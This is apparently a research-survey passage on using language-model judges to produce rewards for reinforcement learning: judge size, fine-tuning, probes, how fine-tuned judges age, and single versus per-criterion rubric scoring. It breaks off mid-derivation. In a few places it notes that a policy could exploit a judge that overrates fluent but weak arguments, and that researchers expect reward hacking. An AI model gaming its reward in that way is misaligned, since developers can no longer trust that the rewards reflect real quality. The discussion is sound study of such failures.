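The size a judge needs depends mainly on how much it has to work out itself. A small model can check a short answer against a supplied correct one almost as well as a larger model. Without the correct answer, a judge with 8 billion parameters may do little better than guess on hard questions. Fine-tuning makes up part of the difference between small and large judges, sometimes with only a few hundred labelled examples, but a fine-tuned judge often does worse on questions and responses unlike those in its training data.

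### Checking an answer against a reference

In *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents*, Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy to answer questions by searching the web. Each question had a short known answer, such as a date or a name, so the judge only had to decide whether the policy's answer meant the same thing. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the judge during training and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which costs five times as much, to grade the finished policies.

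Flash-Lite and Flash gave the same verdict on 1,148 of 1,176 answers (97.62%). Wan and colleagues read the other 28 and found that Flash-Lite was wrong in 15 and Flash in 13, so Flash would have cost five times as much for almost no gain in accuracy. They also trained a policy with OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano as the judge, which is even cheaper than Flash-Lite, and saw no clear difference in the result.

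Checking whether an answer matches the correct one is easy for a language model but hard for a simple program. Many earlier projects rewarded word overlap between the policy's answer and the correct one. By that measure, the wrong date "June 3, 1943" scores 0.67 when the correct answer is "2 June 1943", while the right number "56,000" scores 0 when the correct answer is written "56000". Policies trained on Flash-Lite's verdicts did much better than those trained on word overlap.

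Wan and colleagues warn that their questions have few valid answers. For broader questions, nobody can list every good answer in advance, and the reward has to reflect degrees of quality.

### Judging without a reference

To judge answers to hard questions without a reference answer, a model has to come close to solving the questions itself. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested judges on PPE Correctness, a benchmark of about 12,700 pairs of responses to questions with checkable answers. The judge doesn't see the correct answer, and guessing scores 50%. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters scored 54.7%, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion scored 65.7%, and DeepSeek-R1 with 671 billion scored 76.5%.

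Smaller judges can also fail on easier material. Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters scored barely above chance on RewardBench when it didn't reason at length. But some tasks need a larger judge than others, and Lee and colleagues trained a good summarisation policy with their smallest judge, even though its agreement with people was modest.

A developer can sometimes make open-ended judging more like reference checking by writing the necessary knowledge into the criteria. *QUBRIC* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about why water expands when it freezes. If the criterion is "a scientifically accurate explanation", the judge has to decide what is accurate, but if the criterion is that the response mentions hydrogen bonding as the cause, the judge only has to look for it. A model does the difficult work once, before training, when it writes the criteria by comparing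 a strong model's answer with the policy's.

### Fine-tuning a judge to score without reasoning

Some questions have no answer that a developer could write down. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* covers an extreme case, judging critiques of arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety strategy. The researchers wanted a judge that would reproduce human experts' ratings of the critiques from a single pass through the model.

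They started with Qwen 3.6-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters. The model gives a digit from 0 to 9, and the software calculates the expected score. Before any training, they compared this direct scoring with letting the model reason first, both for Qwen and for Anthropic's much stronger Claude Opus 4.8. The table shows weighted ranking error, which measures how far the judge's ordering of critiques departs from the experts', so lower is better.

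| Judge | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6-27B | 0.1082 | 0.0997 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.0651 | 0.0501 |

Reasoning lowered Qwen's error by 8% and Opus's by 23%. The comparison slightly favours reasoning for Qwen, because its results with reasoning use three samples per critique, while the expected score without reasoning uses one pass. Opus's interface doesn't provide probabilities, so the researchers approximated its score without reasoning by averaging eight ratings from 0 to 99, with extended thinking turned off.

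#### Why the training target is spread over several digits

Training such a judge by pushing its expected score towards the expert's rating can go wrong, because very different distributions can have the same average. If the expert's rating is 4.5, a judge can match it by putting half its probability on 0 and half on 9, as if the critique were either worthless or superb.

The researchers instead gave the judge a target probability for every digit, in the shape of a bell curve centred on the expert's rating $r$:

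$$q(k) = \frac{e^{-(k-r)^2/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_{j=0}^{9} e^{-(j-r)^2/2\sigma^2}}, \qquad \text{loss} = -\sum_{k=0}^{9} q(k)\log p(k)$$

Here $p(k)$ is the judge's probability for digit $k$, and $\sigma$ sets the width of the curve. For example, with a rating of 6 and $\sigma = 1$, the target is about 40% on 6, 24% each on 5 and 7, and 5% each on 4 and 8. The loss is smallest when the judge reproduces this distribution, so the half-and-half solution no longer minimises it. A target with all its probability on 6 would also rule out that solution, but it would penalise probability on 7 as heavily as probability on 0. The spread also reflects the uncertainty in the experts' own ratings.

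The team trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of added parameters, and left the model's original parameters unchanged. The adapter had rank 16, so it could adjust each of the model's large matrices in only 16 independent directions. This keeps training costs low and limits how much the judge can change.

#### What the training improved

The researchers split the data into training and test sets five different ways, and the trained judge beat the original on all five test sets. It closed about half the gap to Opus 4.8 with reasoning and often matched Claude Sonnet 4.5.

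These results came from three passes through the training data, which was too few. On one of the five divisions, error fell from 0.1106 to 0.0758 after three passes and to 0.0532 after twelve, even though the longer run used 262 critiques instead of 343. For Mandarin translations of the same test critiques, error fell from 0.0980 to 0.0835 and then to 0.0547. The twelve-pass result covers only one division, but training cut the error there by about half, while reasoning cut the untrained model's error by 8%.

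Most of the improvement came from recognising bad critiques. The table covers critiques in one test set that the experts rated 0.1 or below on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Author of the weak critique | Number | Untrained judge's average score | Untrained judge scored 0.9 or more | Trained judge scored 0.9 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 58 | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
| Human | 42 | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

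The untrained judge may have scored fluent, confident prose as if it were good argument. How the dataset was built may also contribute, because other judge models had helped select the model-written critiques, which favours critiques that judges overrate. Either way, the flaw would be serious in a reward because the policy is also a language model. If nearly a third of its worst arguments could earn top marks, training would teach it to write more of them.

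The trained judge kept its advantage when the researchers had the critiques reworded, so it hadn't simply memorised phrases. It could still be relying on other superficial features that survive rewording. The researchers have not yet used the judge as a reward, and they expect reward hacking to be a major problem when someone does.

### Training only a probe

Leaving the judge unchanged and training a probe, a small classifier that reads the judge's internal activations, takes even less compute. In Girrbach and colleagues' tests, probes were mostly a fallback. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that probes gave a much larger benefit with smaller judges, and also trained policies on the results.

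The judge reads a science question, a response and one criterion, and decides whether the response meets the criterion. Xie and colleagues compared three ways of getting the verdict from Qwen3 models: having the model write it, comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no", and using a probe trained on GPT-4o's verdicts. The middle columns of the table give macro-F1 against GPT-4o's verdicts, which combines accuracy on met and unmet criteria and equals 1 for perfect agreement. The last column gives GPT-4o's score for a 4-billion-parameter policy trained with GRPO using the probe as the judge.

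| Qwen3 judge | Written verdict | Yes/no probabilities | Probe | Policy trained with the probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.413 | 0.433 | 0.793 | 0.562 |
| 1.7B | 0.443 | 0.449 | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| 4B | 0.496 | 0.738 | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| 8B | 0.609 | 0.756 | 0.864 | 0.506 |

The policy scored 0.232 before training and 0.594 after training with the written verdicts of the 8-billion-parameter judge. The 1.7-billion-parameter probe therefore produced a better policy, and it used 2.3 hours of judging time, compared with 25 for the larger judge. The difference in total run time was smaller, 8.9 hours compared with 11.2, because the system judged many responses in parallel and the rest of the training took just as long.

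The probe for these runs was trained on 500 responses, which cost about $2.43 to label. In separate tests of training-set size, the probe reached a macro-F1 of 0.805 with 100 questions and 0.834 with 1,000. Fine-tuning the whole 1.7-billion-parameter model to write verdicts raised its macro-F1 from 0.443 to 0.708, still well below the probe's.

#### Why the larger probes trained worse policies

The larger probes agreed with GPT-4o slightly more often, but the policy trained with the 8-billion-parameter probe was the worst of the four. Xie and colleagues suggest that the larger probes scored too many responses close to the maximum, which left GRPO with little difference between scores to learn from. Using log-odds instead of probabilities as the reward might reduce this problem. Each policy's score seems to come from a single training run, so chance may also have affected the ranking of the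 policies.

#### How far to trust the comparison

The experiment favours the probe because GPT-4o both supplied the probe's training labels and graded the policies, whereas the 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote its verdicts was not trained on GPT-4o's labels. A policy trained with an imitation of GPT-4o has an advantage when GPT-4o is the grader. In a blind comparison, members of the research team preferred the probe-trained policy's answer to the untrained policy's in 72 of 100 cases, so the improvement is real. But they did not compare the probe-trained policy with the one trained on written verdicts.

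The agreement figures also understate the value of the yes/no probabilities. Xie and colleagues tuned the probe's cut-off between "met" and "not met" on labelled examples, but they fixed the cut-off for the yes/no method at equal probability. A judge that gives "yes" too high a probability on everything will have low agreement even if it ranks responses well, and GRPO depends mostly on the ranking. They did not train a policy on the yes/no probabilities, which would have been the natural comparison for a developer with no labels.

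### Training a judge to reason

A rating can serve directly as the training target for a judge that doesn't reason, but it doesn't include the reasoning that a reasoning judge should write first. *LitBench* and *ThinknCheck* use a stronger model to write explanations and train the judge to imitate them. *J1* instead uses reinforcement learning, rewarding the judge when its final verdict is right, regardless of the reasoning it writes.

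This requires pairs of responses in which the better one is known. Whitehouse and colleagues made 22,000 such pairs without human labels:

- For 5,000 mathematics problems, they paired a correct solution with one that reached the wrong answer.
- For 17,000 ordinary user requests, they had a model write an altered version of the request and answer that instead. The answer may be well written, but it responds to the wrong request, so it counts as the worse one.

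The judge reads each pair in both orders and receives a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise. One variant gives the reward only if the judge is right in both orders, which discourages it from favouring a response because of its position. GRPO then reinforces the reasoning that led to correct verdicts. Adding a penalty for wrong verdicts or a bonus for correct formatting did not improve results overall.

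| Judge | PPE Correctness | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 54.7% | 69.5% |
| J1 8B | 59.2% | 85.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, untrained | 65.7% | 85.4% |
| J1 70B | 72.9% | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 76.5% | 90.6% |

After training, the 8-billion-parameter judge matched the untrained 70-billion-parameter model on RewardBench but still scored well below it on PPE Correctness. Better reasoning can't fully replace the ability to solve the problem being judged. The 2026 version of *J1* adds a 32-billion-parameter judge based on Qwen, which beats DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3 on some benchmarks.

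#### Training a pointwise judge from pairs

Whitehouse and colleagues also trained a pointwise judge from the same pairs. It scores each response from 0 to 10 without access to the other, and receives the reward if the better response gets the higher score. The judge learns its own scale, so nobody has to define what each score means.

The 8-billion-parameter pointwise judge ranked 53.8% of PPE Correctness pairs correctly and tied on 9.4%. The pairwise version ranked only 39.1% correctly in both orders, which is a harder test, though Whitehouse and colleagues count the difference in favour of the pointwise judge. If each tie earns half a point, the pointwise judge scores 58.5%, almost the same as the pairwise judge's 59.2% in a single order. The pointwise judge's reasoning was also shorter, at 300 to 400 tokens against about 500. For GRPO, it therefore offers similar accuracy with far fewer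 calls.

#### Reinforcement learning compared with imitation

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *JudgeLRM*, also used reinforcement learning, but with GPT-4's scores for both responses as labels. Their judge earns 2 points for putting the responses in the right order and loses 1.5 for the wrong order. It can earn up to 1 more point for scores close to GPT-4's, and another 0.2 for separating the responses at least as widely as GPT-4 did. The reward also includes points for correct formatting.

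They compared this with ordinary supervised fine-tuning of the same Qwen2.5 models. The table shows agreement with the labels on two test sets.

| Judge | GPT-4's labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| 3B, supervised fine-tuning | 83.6% | 70.6% |
| 3B, reinforcement learning | 83.7% | 77.7% |
| 7B, supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 73.6% |
| 7B, reinforcement learning | 83.7% | 78.3% |

Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning performed about equally on labels from GPT-4, which had also labelled the training data. Reinforcement learning was clearly better on the human labels, so supervised fine-tuning may have taught the judges more about GPT-4's habits than about quality. Liu and colleagues likewise found that, after fine-tuning, judges with and without reasoning perform similarly on a fixed test whose labels match the training data. A developer who tests only on such labels could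 miss a real difference.

Chen and colleagues also report that supervised fine-tuning helped least in subject areas where more of the questions required reasoning to judge. With only five areas, this trend is weak evidence by itself, but *Aletheia* (2026) reports a similar pattern for code. It trained 7-billion-parameter judges to pick the best of several programs. The judge trained to reason at length averaged 76.1%, and the one trained without reasoning averaged 57.3%, the worst of the versions tested. The two started from different releases of the same model, which may explain part of the gap.

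### How fine-tuned judges age

A fine-tuned judge learns from the responses of particular models, and newer models write differently and make subtler mistakes. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, measured how this affects judges on difficult mathematics problems. They collected responses from four older models, which solved 17–26% of the problems, and five mostly newer ones, which solved 42–50%. Each test pair contained a correct and an incorrect solution from the same model, and the judge had to pick the correct one in both orders of presentation.

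The team trained three judges in three ways. In all nine cases, a judge trained on the older models' responses was less accurate on the newer models' responses, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. Some of that drop may be because stronger models' mistakes are harder to spot. Comparing judges on the same new responses is a cleaner test. The table does this for judges trained with direct preference optimization, which here teaches a model to favour correct judgements over incorrect ones.

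| Judge | Change in accuracy from old to new responses | Gain from retraining on new responses only | Gain from further training of the old judge on new responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −5.5 | +7.0 | +3.7 |
| Ministral 8B | −1.6 | +4.3 | +4.3 |
| Mistral 24B | −3.2 | +4.4 | +3.7 |

Retraining on new responses improved all three judges, and for two of them, training the old judge further gave most or all of the improvement. The retrained judges remained usable on old responses, scoring between 2.3 points lower and 0.7 points higher than judges trained on those responses. The training method also matters, since supervised fine-tuning on the new responses gained only 0.3 to 2.0 points.

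New questions often reduced accuracy more than new models did. In 17 of 18 comparisons, accuracy was 2.1 to 10.2 points lower on new questions than on new responses to questions from the judge's training data. The largest judge usually lost the most, perhaps because it had memorised more about the training questions.

The prompts for a reinforcement learning run are normally known beforehand, so a developer can fine-tune the judge on responses to those same prompts. This should make the judge more accurate during the run, but its accuracy on that data will then overstate how well it would judge anything else.

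The policy also changes during training, so its responses can become unfamiliar to the judge within a single run. A fine-tuned judge is more vulnerable to this than an off-the-shelf one. The macro-F1 of Xie and colleagues' 1.7-billion-parameter probe fell from 0.835 to 0.741 on responses from two other models. That was still far better than the 0.424 from the same model's yes/no probabilities, so a judge trained on earlier responses may still beat an untrained one. Singh and colleagues' results suggest that it would help to occasionally label some of the current policy's responses and train the judge further on them.

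### Which judges developers report using

NVIDIA trained both *Nemotron 3 Nano* and *Nemotron-Cascade 2* with the same reasoning judge, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507, which has 235 billion parameters but uses only about 22 billion of them for each token. Nemotron 3 Nano has about 30 billion parameters, so the judge was roughly eight times as large. NVIDIA also fine-tuned the judge with its HelpSteer3 framework and adjusted the rewards to favour shorter responses of good quality.

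*Each Prompt Matters* (2025) describes how Shopee, an online retailer, used an 8-billion-parameter judge to train a policy with over a hundred billion parameters. The judge was a version of Qwen3 that had learned to reason from DeepSeek's outputs. It identifies the type of judgement, writes a rubric and an assessment, and then gives its verdict. When a reference answer is available, the policy receives a reward of 1 if its response is at least as good as the reference and 0 if it is worse.

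Both companies had their judges reason first, but two companies are too few to establish what is usual, and their choices don't prove that a judge without reasoning would have done worse. The difference in size fits the pattern in the experiments. NVIDIA's judge compares open-ended responses with one another and must determine what makes a response good, while Shopee's much smaller judge is given an example.

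## Asking for one overall score or judging each criterion

Most responses have to meet several criteria, and a developer can ask the judge for one overall score or a separate score on each criterion. Separate scores keep information that an overall score loses, and different judges rank models more consistently when they score each criterion separately. But when researchers at RAND compared both approaches with human experts' grades, a single score based on the whole rubric was usually more accurate. Separate scores seem to work best when the criteria are concrete and specific to the prompt.

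### What an overall score leaves out

Suppose a user asks how to store cooked rice safely. One response gives correct advice about refrigeration but doesn't mention reheating. Another covers cooling, storage and reheating but wrongly claims that rice keeps for a day at room temperature. A judge that scores each criterion might give the first response 9 for accuracy and 5 for completeness, and the second 5 for accuracy and 9 for completeness. If asked for one overall score, it might give both a 7.

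In GRPO, the two responses then get the same advantage, so the policy doesn't learn to prefer the safe one. The overall score combines accuracy and completeness using weights that the developer can't see or change afterwards. With separate scores, a developer who counts accuracy twice as heavily as completeness gets 7.7 for the first response and 6.3 for the second. Using the judge's expected score instead of its printed one might break the tie, but the result would still depend on the hidden weights.

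Even when a judge scores each criterion separately, a response's confident tone may raise its scores for accuracy and completeness. Researchers who study human graders call this the halo effect. If the effect is strong, five criterion scores contain little more information than one.

### Whether overall verdicts follow from the criteria

In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) tested whether a judge's overall verdicts match its verdicts on individual criteria. They used Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult questions from chatbot users. In one reply, the judge compared a model's answer with a baseline answer on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, considered how much each criterion should count for that question, and gave an overall verdict.

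The researchers fitted a regression that predicts the overall verdict $o_i$ from the five criterion scores $f_{ij}$:

$$o_i = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{5} \beta_j f_{ij} + \varepsilon_i$$

They also fitted a more flexible version with squares and products of the scores. The table shows how much of the variation in overall verdicts the better of the two versions left unexplained.

| Judge | Unexplained variation |
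|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, extended reasoning | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, no extended reasoning | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, extended reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, no extended reasoning | 87.4–90.5% |

Some of this variation is legitimate, because judges were told to weigh the criteria differently for different questions, while the regression uses the same weights throughout. Technical failures also contributed. The software couldn't extract criterion scores from about 13–17% of DeepSeek-R1-32B's replies in the settings without extended reasoning, and recorded those as ties. But QwQ-32B had few such failures, and the regression still left well over half of its variation unexplained. GPT-4o mini had the same instructions and was much more consistent, so the problem depends heavily on the judge.

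Scores on different criteria were also strongly correlated. Averaged over the four judges, the rank correlation between most pairs of criteria was above 0.93. Part of that reflects real differences in quality, because the models compared ranged from OPT-125M, a tiny 2022 model that fails on nearly everything, to versions of GPT-4. Responses from a single policy are much more alike, so their criterion scores might correlate less.

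Feuer and colleagues had no human verdicts for comparison, so they can't tell whether the overall or the criterion scores were more accurate. But their results show that a developer shouldn't assume an overall score follows the rubric in the prompt. The inconsistency is easy to miss in the benchmark's final rankings, which combine verdicts on many questions, because there the criteria explained almost all the differences between models. Reinforcement learning rewards individual responses, where the inconsistency is much larger.

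### How strong the halo effect is

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured halo in the scores that twelve models gave to 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam. The models scored each essay on five criteria in a single reply of at most 100 tokens, which left little room for reasoning. The measure of halo was the correlation that remained between criterion scores after a statistical model had accounted for essay quality, judge harshness and the difficulty of each criterion.

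Six inexpensive judges then scored each criterion in a separate call. The median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and it fell for five of the six judges. This is the most relevant evidence for scoring without reasoning, although less halo doesn't guarantee more accurate scores.

Trained people show halo too. On two sets of English essays with scores for separate traits, the judges showed less halo than the two human graders. The judges' median was 0.19 on the first set, where the graders had 0.36 and 0.47, and 0.37 on the second, where the graders had 0.53 and 0.59. An earlier comparison in the same study, which used different essays for people and models, had suggested the opposite, and Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved.

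Evidence from other tasks is mixed. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) reviews research in which judges often confused distinct criteria such as fluency and relevance. But *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) finds that two judges separated four criteria for summaries about as much as experts did on average, though they grouped the criteria differently. Crowd workers separated them much less, almost as if they had scored one quality four times.

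### Evidence that separate verdicts help

*LLM-Rubric* (Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues, 2025), an early system, asked a judge nine questions about a conversation with an AI assistant, covering qualities such as naturalness, conciseness and citation quality. A small neural network combined the judge's probabilities for all the possible answers to each question to predict how satisfied a particular person would be on a scale from 1 to 4. Its typical error was below 0.5, about half that of the uncalibrated baseline.

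The network had learned from human ratings, including how individual raters differ, so the improvement can't be credited to the separate questions alone. But the experiment shows that criterion scores can contain useful information even when the judge's own answers agree poorly with people's.

A newer paper, *Prosa* (Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues, 2026), compares the two methods on a benchmark of 1,000 real conversations in Brazilian Portuguese. GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 Flash and the Brazilian model Sabiá-4 each judged 16 models both ways. In the first method, the judge read a checklist but gave a single score from 1 to 10. In the second, it answered yes or no to each of about 13 criteria written for that conversation, all in one call.

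| Method | Models with the same rank, for the pair of judges that differed most | Average rank correlation between judges |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 7 of 16 | 0.986 |
| Yes/no verdicts | 14 of 16 | 0.998 |
| Yes/no verdicts after removing weak criteria | 16 of 16 | 1.000 |

The rank correlations were high throughout, so the disagreements over overall scores mostly involved models close together in the ranking. The last row also overstates the improvement, because the researchers removed 35% of the criteria using results from these same models and judges. One of their filters dropped criteria that the two best models failed but the worst passed. The middle row is a fairer test of judging each criterion separately, and it still shows a clear improvement.

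Malaquias Junior and colleagues suggest that their criteria could also serve as a training reward, but they measured agreement between judges and didn't compare the verdicts with human ones. Judges can agree because they make the same mistakes, as Rao and Callison-Burch found. The near-perfect rankings also come from adding up thousands of verdicts per model. On a single criterion, all three judges agreed 87.6% of the time before filtering. A reward for one response uses only about 13 verdicts, so each error affects it much more.

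### RAND's evidence for a single score

Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, compared judges with human experts at the research organisation RAND. They used five models, none trained to reason at length, on four sets of material:

- 235 persuasive essays by school pupils, graded from 1 to 6
- 596 responses to harmful requests, graded from 0 to 3 for how far they complied
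- 48 answers to biology questions, each with its own checklist of 1 to 22 items
- records of AI agents trying to order DNA from a supplier, graded from 0 to 6

The simplest method was to put the whole rubric in one prompt and ask for one score. The researchers also tried two ways of splitting the rubric. For the essays and harmful requests, OpenAI's o4-mini broke it into six or nine smaller criteria, and an algorithm chose weights for them using synthetic examples. For the biology answers and DNA orders, the judge checked each item in a separate call, and the software added up the yes/no results.

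The table gives the average distance from the experts' grades as a fraction of the scale, so 0.10 on the essays is half a grade. The first number in each cell is the error with one rubric and one score, and the second is the error after splitting the rubric into separate criteria.

| Judge | Essays | Harmful requests | Biology answers | DNA orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.134 / 0.136 | 0.098 / 0.235 | 0.120 / 0.144 | 0.038 / 0.086 |
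| GPT-4o | 0.119 / 0.155 | 0.105 / 0.196 | 0.131 / 0.146 | 0.045 / 0.076 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.128 / 0.142 | 0.114 / 0.218 | 0.152 / 0.136 | 0.041 / 0.086 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.129 / 0.167 | 0.146 / 0.251 | 0.175 / 0.148 | 0.105 / 0.131 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.136 / 0.180 | 0.133 / 0.387 | 0.263 / 0.155 | 0.060 / 0.081 |

Splitting increased the error in 17 of the 20 comparisons. On harmful requests, the average error more than doubled. (RAND's headline figure, a reduction in error of 9 to 25 percentage points, compares the single rubric with weaker judge models and doesn't measure the effect of splitting.)

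The three exceptions are all smaller models grading biology answers. Dev and colleagues suggest that these models have trouble handling many items at once. With only 48 answers, the gains for the two OpenAI models could be due to chance, but Claude 3.5 Haiku's gain is large. The same models did worse on the DNA orders when they judged each item separately, so size alone doesn't determine which method is better.

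Separate checks also became more accurate as the checklists got longer. This is partly because one wrong verdict changes the score by the full scale on a one-item list, but by only a twentieth of that on a 20-item list. Very few questions had the longest lists, so this trend is tentative.

#### How far the result applies to a training reward

Several features of the experiment favoured the single score. The experts had graded each essay as a whole, so a judge that gave one score was copying their method. Whether a response complies with a harmful request is close to a single question, and dividing it into nine criteria may have made the judge consider things the experts had not. Splitting sometimes helped on the biology answers, which came with the checklists the experts had used.

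The weights were also a problem. With GPT-4.1 mini as judge, scores based on the six essay criteria had an error of 0.090 on synthetic essays but 0.142 on real ones. Dev and colleagues think the method overfitted to the synthetic examples.

Finally, the error measure penalises a judge for being consistently harsh or generous, which makes no difference in GRPO. A split rubric could give scores far from the experts' and still rank the responses correctly. RAND's figures are therefore good evidence against splitting the rubric when a developer needs accurate grades, but weaker evidence about which method ranks a policy's responses better.

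Each conversation in Prosa had its own criteria, which also made them more like the biology checklists than the essay criteria. A small judge can look for a specific fact more easily than it can score "critical thinking" from 1 to 6. This fits the earlier example from *QUBRIC*, in which a criterion named the scientific explanation the judge had to find.

### The criteria can miss something important

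A response can satisfy every item on a checklist and still be poor. *Many Voices, One Reward* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for the history and investment strategy of every company on the NASDAQ. One model's checklist included items for listing all the companies and describing each one. A better checklist included items for acknowledging that this was impractical and offering a narrower scope. A judge giving an overall score might notice the problem unprompted, but a judge using the first checklist could not reflect it in the score.

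The researchers had the same model write the criteria and then judge each criterion in a separate yes/no call. They varied only how the model wrote the criteria. In the best version, it wrote them from five points of view, including those of a user, a subject expert and an educator. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench 2.

| Judge | Criteria from the question alone | Criteria after seeing a sample response | Criteria from five points of view |
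|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 29.4% | 40.3% | 51.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 37.6% | 50.7% | 59.2% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 42.3% | 54.9% | 65.3% |

Better criteria added about 22 points for the smallest model, more than the 13 or 14 points it would have gained from being ten times larger. Fu and colleagues didn't have the same judges give an overall score, so their results don't show whether judging each criterion separately helped. They do show that testing criterion scoring with a poor list of criteria can underestimate how well it works.

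### Three prompt formats compared

A developer can ask for an overall score in one call, ask for all the criterion scores in one call, or make a separate call for each criterion. The table compares these options for eight responses and five criteria. As in the earlier caching example, it assumes 600 tokens of instructions and user prompt, 400 tokens per response and 50 per criterion.

| | One overall score | All criterion scores in one call | One call per criterion |
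|---|---|---|---|
| Calls | 8 | 8 | 40 |
| Tokens read, with caching | 4,050 | 4,050 | 5,800 |
| Tokens read, without caching | 10,000 | 10,000 | 42,000 |
| Tokens written without reasoning | 1 per response | One per criterion, plus labels | 1 per criterion |
| Effect of one criterion on another | The judge merges them all | Later scores can follow earlier ones | Smallest, but some halo remains |
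| Usable without reasoning | Yes | Yes, though the scores aren't independent | Yes, with separate probabilities for each criterion |

When the judge scores all the criteria in one call, its verdict on one criterion can depend on which others are in the prompt. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) calls this rubric interference. An ideal judge would give the same verdict on each criterion regardless of the others.

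Rao and Callison-Burch tested whether the format changes the verdicts of three inexpensive judges, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Each judged the same 5,003 combinations of response and criterion twice, once with a separate call for each criterion and once with the whole rubric in one call. The two verdicts differed in 24.3%, 11.6% and 22.6% of cases, respectively. Much of this was ordinary variation, since repeating an identical whole-rubric request changed 13.8%, 7.4% and 12.1% of verdicts in a smaller sample. Changing the format altered another 4 to 10% of verdicts in that sample.

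The changes didn't make either format clearly more accurate. Across all nine datasets, using the whole rubric was 0.3 to 1.5 points more accurate, but the advantage for Luna and Gemini came entirely from one set of learner essays, where both judges also became less harsh. Without those essays, the differences ranged from −0.7 to +1.2 points and could easily be due to chance.

Separate calls cost about 1.8 times as much for Luna and Gemini and 1.2 times as much for DeepSeek, so scoring all the criteria together is better value for judges like these, which write out their reasoning. The researchers didn't test any of the three without reasoning. Small judges that answer immediately may find it harder to handle several criteria at once, and Sunkavalli's halo results give some reason to score them separately.

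When a judge that answers immediately scores every criterion in one call, its earlier scores can also affect its later ones. Once it has printed a 9 for accuracy, that 9 is part of the text it uses to score completeness. Keeping the criteria in the same order for every response to a prompt at least prevents differences in order from affecting the comparison. Decision models such as Jev don't print scores, so they avoid this problem, but Rao and Callison-Burch didn't test whether criteria sent in one request still influence one another.

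### When to use each format

An overall score is better when the developer wants to predict an overall human judgement, such as an essay grade, or can't list what makes a response good. It also suits a requirement that is a single question, such as whether a response complied with a harmful request. The prompt should still state what matters, since Lail and Markham found that even one sentence of criteria improved accuracy.

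Scoring every criterion in one call works well when the judge reasons before scoring, particularly if the rubric is fairly short and the developer wants to see which requirements the policy is failing. It also suits commercial models without cheap caching, because with separate calls the developer would pay for the judge to read each response several times.

Using a separate call for each criterion makes most sense for a small open judge that scores without reasoning, when the criteria are concrete and the server can cache the shared text. Each call then gives a yes/no probability or expected score for one criterion alone. Splitting won't help a judge that can't assess even one criterion. Xie and colleagues' smallest Qwen3 judges performed poorly on single criteria until the researchers trained a probe on the models' activations.

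A developer who worries about gaps in the checklist can include an overall question as one more criterion, which adds one call per response. If responses often pass every specific criterion but score badly on the overall question, the checklist is probably missing something.

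## Combining criterion scores into one reward

When the judge scores each criterion separately, developers need a formula to combine the scores into one reward. Most use a weighted sum, but a criterion's weight may not reflect its actual influence on the reward, because a judge's scores may vary far more on one criterion than on another. A sum also lets the policy make up for missing an important requirement by meeting several easy ones. In one set of medical training runs, asking the judge for a single overall score produced a better policy than adding up its verdicts on the same criteria.

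### Why equal weights don't give equal influence

Suppose the judge gives a response the scores $d_1, \dots, d_K$ on $K$ criteria with weights $w_1, \dots, w_K$. The reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k d_k}{\sum_k w_k}.$$

*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analyses this formula for judges that answer "yes" or "no" to each criterion without reasoning, using the log-odds as the score. The paper defines a criterion's gain, $\Delta_k$, as the judge's average score for responses that actually meet the criterion minus the average for those that don't. The criterion's influence on the reward depends on $w_k\Delta_k$, so equal weights give equal influence only if the gains are equal.

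Suppose a judge scores responses on three equally weighted criteria. It gives 8 for meeting the first, 2 for meeting each of the others, and 0 for each criterion missed. A response that meets only the first criterion totals 8, while one that meets only the other two totals 4, so the response that meets more criteria gets the lower reward. The first criterion may score higher without being more important, just because it is easier to check and the judge is more confident about it.

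To see when this changes the ranking, Fan and colleagues compare a response $i$ with a response $j$ that meets fewer criteria. With equal weights, the difference between their rewards has three parts:

$$R_i - R_j = \underbrace{\frac{\bar\Delta\,(S_i - S_j)}{K}}_{\text{base signal}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_k (\Delta_k - \bar\Delta)(Y_{ik} - Y_{jk})}_{\text{gain imbalance}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_k (\varepsilon_{ik} - \varepsilon_{jk})}_{\text{residual}}$$

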